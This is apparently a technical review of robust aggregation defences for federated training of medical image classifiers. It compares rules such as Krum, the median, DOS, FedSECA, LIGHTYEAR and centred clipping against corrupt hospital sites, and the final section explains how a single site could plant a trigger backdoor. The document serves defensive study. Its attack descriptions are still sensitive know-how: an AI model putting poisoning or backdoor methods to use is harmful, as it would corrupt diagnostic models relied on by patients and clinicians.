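- Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

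Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single parameter and send updates of −2.0, +0.08, +0.10, +0.12 and +0.15, and the server is set up to tolerate one bad site. The four honest hospitals' updates average +0.11, but including −2.0 brings the mean to −0.31, which has the wrong sign. The median is +0.10. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest updates and averages the other three, which also gives +0.10. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. This is again +0.10, which scores 0.0008, compared with about 8.7 for −2.0.

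The rules differ more when the model has millions of parameters. Krum uses one site's update in each round and discards the rest. The median and the trimmed mean draw on many sites, but they may produce a combination of values that no site sent. Krum and the trimmed mean also require the operator to guess the number of bad sites in advance, and Krum needs a minimum number of sites to work.

### How Distance-based Outlier Suppression works

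The new rule, Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), needs no such guess. In each round the server takes four steps.

1. It measures the distance between every pair of returned models in two ways. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. The cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. With ten sites, this gives two tables of ten rows and ten columns.
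2. It runs an existing algorithm called COPOD (copula-based outlier detection) on each table. COPOD gives every site a score that is higher the more unusual its row of distances is. The server averages each site's two scores.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. It averages the sites' models using those weights.

The formula for the weight of site i, with outlier score rᵢ, is:

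wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ)

Euclidean and cosine distance reveal different faults. If a site multiplies all its model's parameters by 100, the cosine distance doesn't change but the Euclidean distance becomes huge. A model whose parameter vector points in the wrong direction can have an ordinary Euclidean distance but will have a large cosine distance.

Suppose four sites have outlier scores of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Since exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−4) is 0.018, dividing by their total of 1.122 gives the first three sites weights of about 0.33 each and the fourth a weight of 0.016, a twentieth as much. If the first three send updates of +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12 and the fourth sends −2.0, an equal average would be −0.425. The weighted average is +0.066, which has the right sign but is a third smaller than the +0.10 average of the first three. DOS therefore reduces the effect of a bad update but doesn't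 remove it, because the site's weight never quite reaches zero.

As with RACOON's equal weights, image counts play no part in the formula.

### Results on chest X-rays

Alkhunaizi and colleagues divided 191,456 CheXpert images equally among ten simulated sites. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet50 network used in the five-collection simulation, for 100 rounds. The score is the model's average AUC across 13 findings on one shared test set. In the table, "noise" means that a site sent random numbers.

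| Aggregation rule | No attack | One site flips labels | Two send noise, two flip labels | Four send noise | Four send noise or inflated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DOS | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

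Plain averaging scored 0.50, no better than guessing, in every test with noise. DOS never scored below 0.67, but the much simpler median did just as well in the first four columns and fell behind only in the last. Krum matched DOS in the last column but scored 0.66 when there was no attack, probably because it uses only one site's update per round. The trimmed mean failed against four noisy sites, presumably because it discarded too few values to remove all the noisy ones.

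In another test, four sites sent updates designed to get past Krum. Krum's AUC fell to 0.50, while DOS had an AUC of 0.65. This is weak evidence for DOS because the attack targeted a different rule.

### What the average hides about one diagnosis

One site with flipped labels lowered the AUC of plain averaging only from 0.70 to 0.69. DOS also scored 0.69, so it gave no measurable protection. The small drop could hide a large loss on one finding, because the score is an average over 13 findings. If the model lost all ability to recognise one of them, so that the AUC for that finding fell from 0.70 to 0.50, and the other 12 were unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.015. Alkhunaizi and colleagues acknowledge that flipped labels reduce accuracy for the targeted diagnosis, but they don't publish separate scores for each finding.

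Even the AUC for the affected finding could stay the same despite the damage, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. Suppose one of ten equal sites reverses all its pneumonia labels, and the shared model learns from the mixture as it would from pooled data. X-rays with a true pneumonia probability of 90% will be labeled positive 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and those with a true probability of 5% will be labeled positive 14% of the time. A model that learns these probabilities still ranks the patients correctly, so its AUC doesn't change. But its estimated risk is now at least 10% for every patient, so a hospital that follows up everyone above 10% would follow up practically everyone.

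Flipped labels are also hard to filter out. According to *AntiFLipper* (2025), they can lower accuracy on the affected classes even when only a minority of sites have them, and the resulting updates can be normal in size. The paper's defence compares the accuracy each site reports with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. When 40% of sites flipped all their labels, mean accuracy was 72.0% with this defence and 69.2% with the best alternative. The test used small everyday photographs, so it is weak evidence of how the defence would perform on X-rays.

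### Results on dermatoscopy images

For HAM10000, Alkhunaizi and colleagues gave each of ten simulated sites a different mix of diagnoses. They trained a small network for 250 rounds on 8,910 images and tested it on 1,105. They then increased the number of bad sites one at a time.

| Bad sites out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with DOS | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.554 |

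DOS worked with up to half the sites bad but failed when six were. Any method that looks for outliers has a similar limit because it treats the majority of sites as normal. Once most sites are bad, the honest ones can look like outliers.

The AUC was slightly higher with four or five bad sites than with none. Bad sites are unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of about 0.01 are probably due to chance. Several of the gaps between DOS and the median on chest X-rays are no bigger, so they are probably due to chance too.

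Another series of tests varied the number of sites while keeping 40% of them bad. The AUC was 0.725 with 5 sites and fell gradually to 0.674 with 40, which Alkhunaizi and colleagues attribute to slower training. This is mildly encouraging for hospitals, whose federations are small. But the paper gives results only for DOS on HAM10000, so we can't tell whether the median would have done as well.

### Why these tests were easy

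Splitting one collection into equal random portions makes honest sites look alike. Ten such portions of CheXpert share the same scanners, sort of patients and labelling program, so their updates should be similar, and a bad one stands out. The HAM10000 sites differed in their diagnoses, but the split did not follow the real division between Vienna and Queensland. Malkani criticizes the field more broadly for mostly testing robust rules on dozens of artificial sites of equal size.

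The classifiers were also weak. An AUC of 0.70 without any attack is well below the 0.808 that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached on CheXpert, although they used a larger network and only seven labels. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Alkhunaizi and colleagues describe the chest X-ray figures as averages over all rounds, including the early ones. (That description is hard to reconcile with the median's 0.54 in the last column. They report that the median began to deteriorate only at round 60, so to average 0.54 it would have had to score far below chance afterwards.) A model that has learned only the more obvious signs of disease has less accuracy to lose, so the tests can't show whether DOS would preserve the finer distinctions that a clinically useful classifier needs.

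Most of the attacks were crude. Random numbers are about the easiest bad update to recognise, and they look more like a software failure than a careful attack. Alkhunaizi and colleagues argued that DOS would be hard to circumvent because it combines three techniques. But *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) found that updates kept close to honest ones still degraded models behind such filters, by up to 28%. The 2022 results are therefore better evidence of protection against malfunctions than against an attacker who knows the server filters updates.

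### A retest with real dermatology centres

*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) tested DOS again on ISIC images divided among the six centres they came from. The study's purpose was to promote a newer rule, but it did not come from rivals, since Karthik Nandakumar worked on both studies. Two of the six centres acted as attackers, and they knew the other sites' updates and the server's defence.

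The newer rule, FedSECA, has the sites vote on whether each parameter should rise or fall. A site's vote counts for more if its update mostly agrees with the other sites' updates. The server limits unusually large changes, keeps only the largest tenth of each site's changes, and averages those that go in the winning direction.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a disease's cases that the model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The last column shows the average score across eight scenarios, seven with an attack and one without.

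| Aggregation rule | No attack | Two sites flip labels | Two sites inflate their updates | Average of eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Krum | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DOS | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FedSECA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With six honest centres, DOS lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.49, though it had not lowered it on the equal portions of CheXpert. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the drop to such filters' assumption that an update far from the others is probably malicious. Among real centres, it may only reflect differences between the centres. Krum did even worse, but its guarantee against two bad sites requires more than six sites in total.

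The results for flipped labels are the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, such as the clinic whose software codes melanomas as moles. Plain averaging scored 0.59, higher than any of the four robust rules in the table and more than twice as high as DOS. A coordinator who used DOS as a precaution against coding errors would have made the classifier worse whether or not the errors occurred.

DOS was clearly better than plain averaging in only one of the seven attacks, where it scored 0.51 against 0.01. FedSECA was much steadier and never fell below 0.45, but with honest centres it scored a third less than plain averaging. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that FedSECA discards small changes that help to distinguish similar skin lesions. A hospital that considers a serious attack unlikely might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lower score.

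### Letting each hospital choose whose models to accept

The server has no patient images, so it can only assess a model by its parameters, but the hospitals could assess it by its behaviour. *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) proposes LIGHTYEAR, a system with no central server. Each site sends its model to all the others and decides which of the models it receives to average with its own.

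To decide whether to accept an incoming model, a site runs it and its own model on a private set of validation images. For each pair of images, the site calculates how much a small adjustment to a model's last layer that changes the answer for one image would also change the answer for the other. It puts the results for each model in a table, compares the two tables, and accepts the incoming model if their agreement score is at least 0.6.

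Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay tested LIGHTYEAR on dermatoscopy images from six medical centres. They compared it with other filters, including ASMR, which two of them had helped to develop. *ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes a method in which the server ranks the sites by how far their models' directions differ from the rest, finds the largest gap in the ranking, and excludes every site beyond it. No one has to guess the number of bad sites, but because there is always a largest gap, the rule seems bound to exclude a site in every round, even when all the hospitals are honest. The original test of ASMR, on tissue images divided equally among ten sites, always included bad sites.

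These are the average accuracies on the dermatoscopy images with one faulty site out of six:

| Fault | Federated averaging | Krum | ASMR | LIGHTYEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the model | 65.4% | 61.2% | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Parameters reversed | 13.1% | 52.9% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| Random, untrained parameters | 66.3% | 61.5% | 70.8% | 72.6% |

LIGHTYEAR did best in all three cases, but plain accuracy makes some of the other results look better than they are. In the full results, five different methods have exactly the same score under various faults, 57.9% with a spread of 21.9 points. Those models most likely gave every image the same diagnosis, probably "mole". If so, Krum's 61.2% is barely better than the score of a model that ignores the image. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, because such a model would score only about 13%.

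These results also can't be compared directly with the AUCs for DOS or the F1 scores for FedSECA, because the measure is different. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem throughout the field, where studies differ in their datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures.

When five of the six sites sent reversed parameters, LIGHTYEAR still scored 75.4%. Nearly every model a site received was then useless, so this figure probably shows how well the sites do by themselves. It is only two points below the score with one faulty site, which suggests that the sites may have gained little from one another. The published tables give no results for a federation without faults or for sites training alone, so we can't tell from them whether they did.

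All the faults in this test were crude, and none involved wrong labels. LIGHTYEAR's agreement score may not detect wrong labels reliably, because it measures whether two models treat the same images as similar, and two models can do that while giving the images different diagnoses. With six sites, the system also needs 30 transfers per round instead of 12. Every hospital sees every other hospital's model, which could reveal something about the patients whose images were used to train it.

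There seems to be no comparable test from 2025 or 2026 of a new filter on chest X-ray diagnosis. Konstantin and colleagues used chest X-rays, but for outlining the lungs, and with only 200 images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and divided among five sites. When one site added noise, LIGHTYEAR reached a Dice score of 84.4%, compared with 79.3% for plain averaging and 87.1% for ASMR. LIGHTYEAR clearly outperformed ASMR only when most sites were faulty, which is much less likely in a hospital federation than a single faulty site.

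## Six dermatology centres and the limits of robust averaging

Hospital federations usually have only a few sites, and one of them may hold more images than all the others combined. In November 2026 Malkani, of Sapienza University of Rome, published an audit of eight aggregation rules in networks of four and six sites. Some of the rules could not work with so few hospitals. Others stopped protecting the shared model once the server weighted the sites by size, and in the worst case they copied the largest site's update and discarded the rest.

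The audit covered three medical collections. The dermatology collection, Fed-ISIC2019, comes from the same six centres that Benjamin and colleagues used to retest DOS.

### The centres and the tests

| Centre | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital Clínic, Barcelona | 9,930 | 53.4% |
| Medical University of Vienna, MoleMax system | 3,163 | 17.0% |
| Medical University of Vienna, DermLite system | 2,691 | 14.5% |
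| Skin cancer practice, Queensland | 1,807 | 9.7% |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | 655 | 3.5% |
| Medical University of Vienna, Heine system | 351 | 1.9% |

The six centres belong to four institutions. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues, who compiled the collection for *FLamby*, divided the images by imaging system, and the Vienna department had used three systems over the years. In a real federation, Vienna would presumably join as one site with a third of the images. An intruder on its network could corrupt all three Vienna centres at once, which is half of the federation and more than any rule in the audit tolerates. Malkani never corrupted more than two centres at a time.

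Malkani tested the rules in two versions, one that weights all sites equally and one that weights them by their number of images. The experiments made each centre the bad one in turn, and did the same with each of the 15 possible pairs. The bad centres sent updates computed from wrong labels, reversed updates, random noise, or updates disguised to look like honest ones. Malkani repeated the dermatoscopy experiments with 20 random seeds and scored the models by balanced accuracy on 4,650 test images, where guessing among the eight diagnoses scores 12.5%.

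The three collections took 54,214 training runs in total. Malkani fixed the settings in a dated protocol before the main runs, which makes them less likely to favour a particular rule. Malkani amended the protocol twice.

### Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping

The audit included federated averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and four other rules. Multi-Krum uses Krum's scores but averages the n − f best-scoring updates instead of selecting only one.

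Bulyan combines Krum with trimming. The server applies Krum repeatedly until it has picked n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it discards the 2f most extreme values in those updates and averages the rest. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced the rule and argues that a proof that training will converge is not enough to make a rule safe.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

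minimise Σᵢ αᵢ · ‖z − Δᵢ‖

Here Δᵢ is site i's update and αᵢ is its weight. With the geometric median, each site in effect pulls z towards its own update with a force equal to its weight, whatever the distance, so a site cannot pull harder by exaggerating its update. With an ordinary mean, the pull grows with distance. For a model with one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed the geometric median for federated training and showed that it withstands arbitrary updates from sites that together hold less than half the total weight.

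Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and limits how far any site can pull away from it:

v ← v + Σᵢ αᵢ · (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

An update within a distance τ of the reference point v counts in full. The server moves any other update straight toward v until it is τ away. In the earlier example, five equal hospitals sent updates of −2.0, +0.08, +0.10, +0.12 and +0.15. If v is +0.09 and τ is 0.05, the bad update lies 2.09 below v but counts as only 0.05 below it. The five differences from v become −0.05, −0.01, +0.01, +0.03 and +0.05. Their average is +0.006, so the new value is +0.096, close to the honest hospitals' average of +0.11.

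*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced centred clipping. Its proof covers federations in which at most 10% of the sites are bad, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the highest share that a proof could cover. One bad site in six is 17%, so for small hospital networks the support for centred clipping comes from experiments. Benjamin and colleagues object that clipping limits only the size of an update, so a bad update still pushes the model in the wrong direction after it is shortened.

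### How many hospitals each rule needs

Krum requires at least 2f + 3 sites to tolerate f bad ones, and Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3. To tolerate one bad site, Krum needs at least five sites and Bulyan seven. To tolerate two, Krum needs at least seven and Bulyan eleven.

Krum has a minimum number of hospitals because it scores each update by comparing it with its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With four hospitals, one of them bad, each update is compared with only one neighbour. Any two updates that were close together would get the best scores, even if both were far from the other two. In Bulyan, the server keeps n − 2f updates and discards 2f values from those, which leaves n − 4f to average. Bulyan's minimum ensures that at least three are left.

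| Rule | 4 sites, 1 bad | 4 sites, 2 bad | 6 sites, 1 bad | 6 sites, 2 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | invalid | valid | same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The trimmed mean equals the median when only two values remain after trimming. With four sites and one presumed bad, the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median. No rule works when two of four sites are bad, because the honest sites have no majority.

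If a coordinator counted the six dermatology centres as four institutions, the left half of the table would apply instead of the right, and the coordinator could no longer use Krum or Multi-Krum.

The minimum number of sites Krum needs depends on the version. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that ignores one fewer of the distant updates, and its guarantee holds as long as fewer than half the sites are bad. With n sites, f of them bad, the squared error of the chosen update is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean. With four hospitals, one of them bad, the factor is 9. This guarantee is loose for hospitals because their honest updates can be far apart.

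A robust averaging rule can perform poorly even when it has the minimum number of sites. The proof of Krum in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that all honest sites draw their data from the same source. Six dermatology centres meet Krum's minimum for one bad site, but when all six were honest, Krum reached a balanced accuracy of only 23.2%, compared with 49.6% for plain averaging with equal weights.

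One remedy for these differences is to mix the updates before filtering them, for example by averaging them in random pairs, so that the honest results look more alike. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), such mixing improves several robust rules but can lower the number of bad sites they tolerate, which is already small in a small federation. If six sites are paired, one bad site spoils one of the three averages. With four sites it spoils one of two, and the server can't tell which one is spoiled.

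### When one centre outweighs the rest

Large hospitals have good reason to want more influence, because their updates reflect more patients. Weighting each centre's updates by its number of images raised the balanced accuracy of plain averaging from 49.6% to 54.8% when all six centres were honest. This gain is a reason to consider weighting a robust rule in the same way.

To find the weighted median of a parameter, the server sorts the sites' values from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The median is the value at which the running total reaches half of the total weight. Barcelona has 53.4% of the weight and the other five centres have 46.6%. Suppose those five send values between −0.05 and +0.12. If Barcelona sends +0.30, the total passes 50% only when Barcelona's weight is added. If it sends −2.0, its value comes first and its weight alone is enough. The server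 adopts Barcelona's value in both cases, and the same happens for every parameter in the model.

The geometric median has the same weakness. Barcelona's update has a weight of 53.4, more than the other centres' combined 46.6, so the median is exactly Barcelona's update. Malkani calls this a "dictatorship". In the training runs he measured, Barcelona supplied practically all of the combined update, while the other five centres had between 0% and 1% of the influence that their image counts should have given them.

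This lowers accuracy even if Barcelona is honest. The weighted median reached a balanced accuracy of 48.9%, about six points less than weighted averaging. The score dropped from 74.3% to 43.1% on the largest Vienna set and from 48.8% to 33.5% in New York, centres whose updates the model ignored.

If Barcelona is corrupt, the weighted median makes its update the shared model's update. With this rule, balanced accuracy fell to between 11.7% and 12.6%, the level expected from guessing, under every attack except those that imitate honest updates. Plain weighted averaging still scored about 21%, so the weighted median, though meant to be robust, did worse than no defence.

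Weighted centred clipping does not copy Barcelona's update, and it scored 54.6% when all the centres were honest. But a corrupt Barcelona would still outweigh the other five centres by 53.4% to 46.6% after the server had shortened all the distant updates to the same length, so the model would move in Barcelona's direction in every round.

Earlier theory had pointed to the problem. Pillutla and colleagues' guarantee for the geometric median depends on the bad sites' share of the weight, however many sites there are in that share. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures corruption as the bad sites' share of all sites or their share of all the data, whichever is larger. By that measure, if Barcelona were corrupt, 53% of the federation would be corrupt, although Barcelona is only one of six sites.

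Weighting can weaken a robust averaging rule well before any site holds half the weight. In the bound by Pillutla and colleagues, the worst-case error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2θ)², where θ is the bad sites' share of the weight. The factor is 2.25 for one of six equal sites and about 5.5 for a site with 28.6%, which was the largest site's share in Malkani's second collection, of American, Canadian and European breast cancer records. When that site attacked, weighting made the damage 1.6 to 2.2 times as large for the median, the geometric median and centred clipping.

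Malkani's versions of the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum avoid the worst of this because the server ignores the sites' sizes when it decides which values or updates to discard, so being large doesn't protect a site's contributions. The server applies the weights only when it averages what is left.

### Lost data or attack damage?

When Barcelona attacked, balanced accuracy under the equally weighted median fell by about 11 points. That drop doesn't by itself show that the defence failed, because a corrupt Barcelona also stops sending good updates, and a robust rule can protect only against the bad ones.

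Malkani separated the two effects with a leave-out control, which is a third training run in which Barcelona takes no part and nobody attacks. The other five centres process exactly the same images in the same order in all three runs, so ordinary randomness hardly affects the comparison. The total drop then splits into two parts:

attacked − honest = (left out − honest) + (attacked − left out)

The first bracket is the balanced accuracy lost by not having Barcelona's honest data, and the remainder is the loss caused by the attack itself. The table gives both in points, and its last column is the sum of the other three.

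| Rule | All honest | Data loss | Attack damage | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal weights* | | | | |
| Federated averaging | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 | 30.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 | 33.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 | 35.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | −7.7 | −3.3 | 33.2 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 | 36.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | −13.5 | +2.0 | 36.5 |
| *Weighted by images* | | | | |
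| Federated averaging | 54.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 | 21.3 |
| Median | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 | 12.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 48.8 | −12.1 | −3.0 | 33.7 |
| Geometric median | 49.0 | −14.6 | −19.5 | 14.9 |
| Centred clipping | 54.6 | −15.6 | −16.1 | 22.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.7 | −17.5 | −1.7 | 33.5 |

With equal weights, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because Barcelona's data were missing and only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. Even excluding Barcelona as corrupt in the first round would have led to the larger loss, so these methods prevented most of the damage a defence can prevent. In the melanoma study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, which involved no attack, leaving out the largest hospital also clearly lowered the pooled model's AUC.

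Multi-Krum did slightly better under attack than with Barcelona absent. In ordinary runs it discarded the Queensland practice's update. Under attack, Barcelona's update was the obvious outlier, so the rule discarded that instead and kept Queensland's.

Malkani averaged the damage over several attacks but left out those that imitate honest updates. These attacks build their updates from the average of all honest updates, including the one Barcelona would have sent, so they restore some of what the model lost without Barcelona's data. Including them would have distorted the comparison by up to 24.9 points.

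Excluding a site is appropriate when it sends nothing useful. But if a hospital mislabels one diagnosis and labels the other seven correctly, excluding it throws away good data along with the bad. Correcting its labels helps much more than filtering its updates.

The robust rules also helped when the corrupt centre was a smaller one. Across all six possible attackers, equal-weight averaging lost a mean total of 9.4 points, and the robust rules lost between 2.2 and 5.5. When two centres other than Barcelona attacked together, averaging lost 15.4 points to the attack, the median lost 6.6 and centred clipping lost 6.2. The weighted median lost nothing because it ignored every centre except Barcelona, including the two attackers.

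### What protection costs when nobody attacks

A federation applies a robust rule in every round, so the rule lowers the shared model's score even when no one attacks. With honest centres and equal weights, the median scored 5.3 points lower than plain averaging, the geometric median 5.4, the trimmed mean 3.1, Multi-Krum 1.6 and centred clipping only 0.2.

The median offers a poor trade-off. When one centre attacks, plain averaging falls to about 40% accuracy, averaged over attackers and attacks. The median starts from 44.3% and loses between 2.2 and 5.5 points, so it ends up at most about two points ahead. Without an attack, it is 5.3 points behind plain averaging. A coordinator might still choose the median to avoid the worst outcomes, which don't show up in an average, but not to improve the classifier's expected accuracy.

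These rules also disadvantage some centres more than others. They give less weight to updates that are far from the others, and on the dermatoscopy images the larger centres' updates tended to be farther away. The median cut Barcelona's influence to about half an equal one-sixth share, although Barcelona holds more than half of the images. The smallest centre, Vienna's Heine set, received about 1.6 times an equal share. Its score rose from 76.6% under averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, but this gain is uncertain because it is based on only 88 test images.

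Barcelona's update was further from the consensus than the Heine set's, although Barcelona has 28 times as many images. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach* explains that random error in an update shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so large sites should be closer to the consensus, and an outlying update from a large site is more suspicious than one from a small site. Barcelona's random error should be about five times smaller than the Heine set's. Presumably its patients and cameras differ from those at the other sites, and more images would not remove that difference. The three Vienna sets may also resemble one another and pull the consensus towards Vienna, but the audit did not test this.

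Multi-Krum gave the Queensland practice no influence at all in honest runs. The rule therefore rejected the centre with perhaps the most distinctive patients, many of whom have severe sun damage. The score at the worst-served centre dropped from 43.8% under averaging to 36.8%. (Malkani's scores for single centres count only diagnoses with at least five test images there, because some centres have no cases of the rare diseases.)

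Rules that favour the middle of the sites' updates may also make the shared model neglect diseases that are rare at every centre. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this effect on handwritten digits, with 16 honest sites. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the other digits were progressively rarer. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and classified 75% of the images correctly, while those trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping were not limited to these two digits. Each site computed its update from a single image at a time, which exaggerates the problem, since a hospital's update normally reflects many images. But in Malkani's results, too, the trimmed mean and centred clipping lost less balanced accuracy than the two medians. The dermatoscopy images are also unbalanced, with about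 half showing moles and some diagnoses making up less than 1%.

### What a centre loses by staying out

In the leave-out runs, Malkani also tested each model on images from the centre left out of training. On the dermatoscopy images, the model scored up to 42 points lower for a centre's own patients when that centre didn't take part.

The 42-point difference probably overstates what a real hospital would lose by staying out of the federation. It compares a shared model trained with the centre's images to one trained without them, but a hospital outside the federation could also train its own model or adapt the shared one to its patients. In RACOON, a hospital that combined its own model with one trained by the others did almost as well as a participant. The difference is better evidence that a dermatoscopy model can fail badly at a centre whose images were not in its training data.

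Under the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, the five smaller centres lost between 0.0 and 0.7 points by leaving. Their participation had made practically no difference because the shared model was already Barcelona's model.

### An average that hides one hospital's losses

A coordinator who watches only the average score can miss serious harm at a single hospital. The clearest example in the audit comes from its third collection, 740 heart-disease records from four hospitals in the United States, Hungary and Switzerland. One attack, which kept its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones, reduced average accuracy the least. With plain averaging, the worst-served honest hospital had no measurable loss. With the robust rules, it lost 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median.

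Weighting had a similar effect without an attack, raising average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowering the worst hospital's score from 66.6% to 63.0%.

An attacker could aim for this kind of harm. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep a model's accuracy within a small margin of normal while making it less fair to particular groups. The corrupt updates are ordinary in size and direction, so a rule that measures distances between updates can't detect them. Catching such an attack requires scoring the model separately for each hospital or group of patients.

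### Four recommendations

Malkani draws four recommendations from the results:

1. Check that the rule is valid for the number of sites before choosing it. A federation of six or fewer should never use Bulyan. Krum and Multi-Krum are unsuitable for four sites, or for six if two may be bad.
2. Keep image counts out of the filtering. The server can apply them after it has discarded the outliers, as in the weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum, or it can use centred clipping with equal weights.
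3. Run leave-out controls when testing a defence, so that nobody abandons a working rule because of a drop that comes from missing data.
4. Monitor the scores of each hospital separately.

Malkani considers equally weighted centred clipping the best compromise because it loses almost no accuracy when every centre is honest. That is true compared with equally weighted averaging, but most federations weight by number of images, and for them the change would lower balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 49.4%. Nearly all of that loss comes from giving up the weights. Weighted Multi-Krum keeps the average at 52.7%, but it excludes Queensland's updates, and the worst-served centre scores nine points lower than with weighted averaging. No rule in the audit keeps the accuracy of weighted averaging, treats the centres evenly and withstands corrupt updates from Barcelona.

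Centred clipping also needs a suitable radius τ. Malkani set it using scores on images held back from training and the distances between honest updates, when all the sites were known to be honest. A real coordinator cannot be sure of that, and Benjamin and colleagues warn that bad sites can distort such estimates from the start. The choice of radius may not be critical, since Karimireddy and colleagues obtained similar accuracy with radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but they tested this on small everyday photographs divided evenly among 25 sites.

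### How far the results carry

The classifier in the audit was much simpler than one a hospital would use. A fixed network, pretrained on everyday photographs, turned each skin image into 1,280 numbers, and the centres trained only a final linear layer of about 10,000 parameters. Malkani chose this design to make 27,620 dermatoscopy runs feasible. When Malkani trained the full network with plain averaging, balanced accuracy averaged 61.5% over two runs. The proof that a site with more than half the weight controls the weighted median doesn't depend on the model, so it also applies to large networks. The losses may be larger or smaller in a full network, which has millions of parameters for an attacker to alter and may respond differently to losing a centre's data.

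The evidence also comes from only three collections with four or six sites each, and none contains chest X-rays. In the five-collection chest X-ray simulation, the largest site had 35% of the images, so no single site could have controlled a weighted median, but two of the larger sites together could have.

Finally, Malkani assumes that every site reports its true number of images. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the server cannot check this, and Benjamin and colleagues used equal weights in their test for that reason. A false count matters more with a weighted median than with plain averaging, because a site that reports more than half of all images controls the model completely. To reach that share, the site with the larger Vienna set would have to report about five times its real number of images, and the smallest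 centre about 52 times. A coordinator who knows roughly how many patients each clinic sees would probably notice the smallest centre's false count, but might miss the Vienna site's.

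## Backdoors: a model that is accurate until it sees a trigger

Most of the attacks in Malkani's audit lowered the shared model's accuracy, so a coordinator who tested the model would have noticed a problem. Testing may miss a backdoor, because the model gives wrong answers only on images that contain a particular feature, called the trigger. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a 2026 survey, credits Bagdasaryan and colleagues with showing that one participant in federated training can plant a backdoor that standard validation misses.

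### How a backdoor enters through one site

In the usual form of the attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some of one site's training images and labels those images with the answer they want the model to give. The site then trains the model on both the altered and the ordinary images. The model learns to diagnose from the ordinary images, as it does at other hospitals, and learns from the altered ones to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The site's update contains both changes.

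Averaging corrects ordinary label errors better than it corrects a backdoor. If one hospital labels its melanomas as moles, the other hospitals still label theirs correctly, and their updates counteract the error. But their images don't contain the trigger, so their updates do little to change the model's response to it. Suppose a single parameter controls that response, and one of five equal sites raises it by 0.10 in every round while the other four leave it alone. The average rises by only 0.02 per round, but by 1.0 over 50 rounds. In a real network each parameter serves many purposes, so training at the other hospitals probably weakens a backdoor somewhat.

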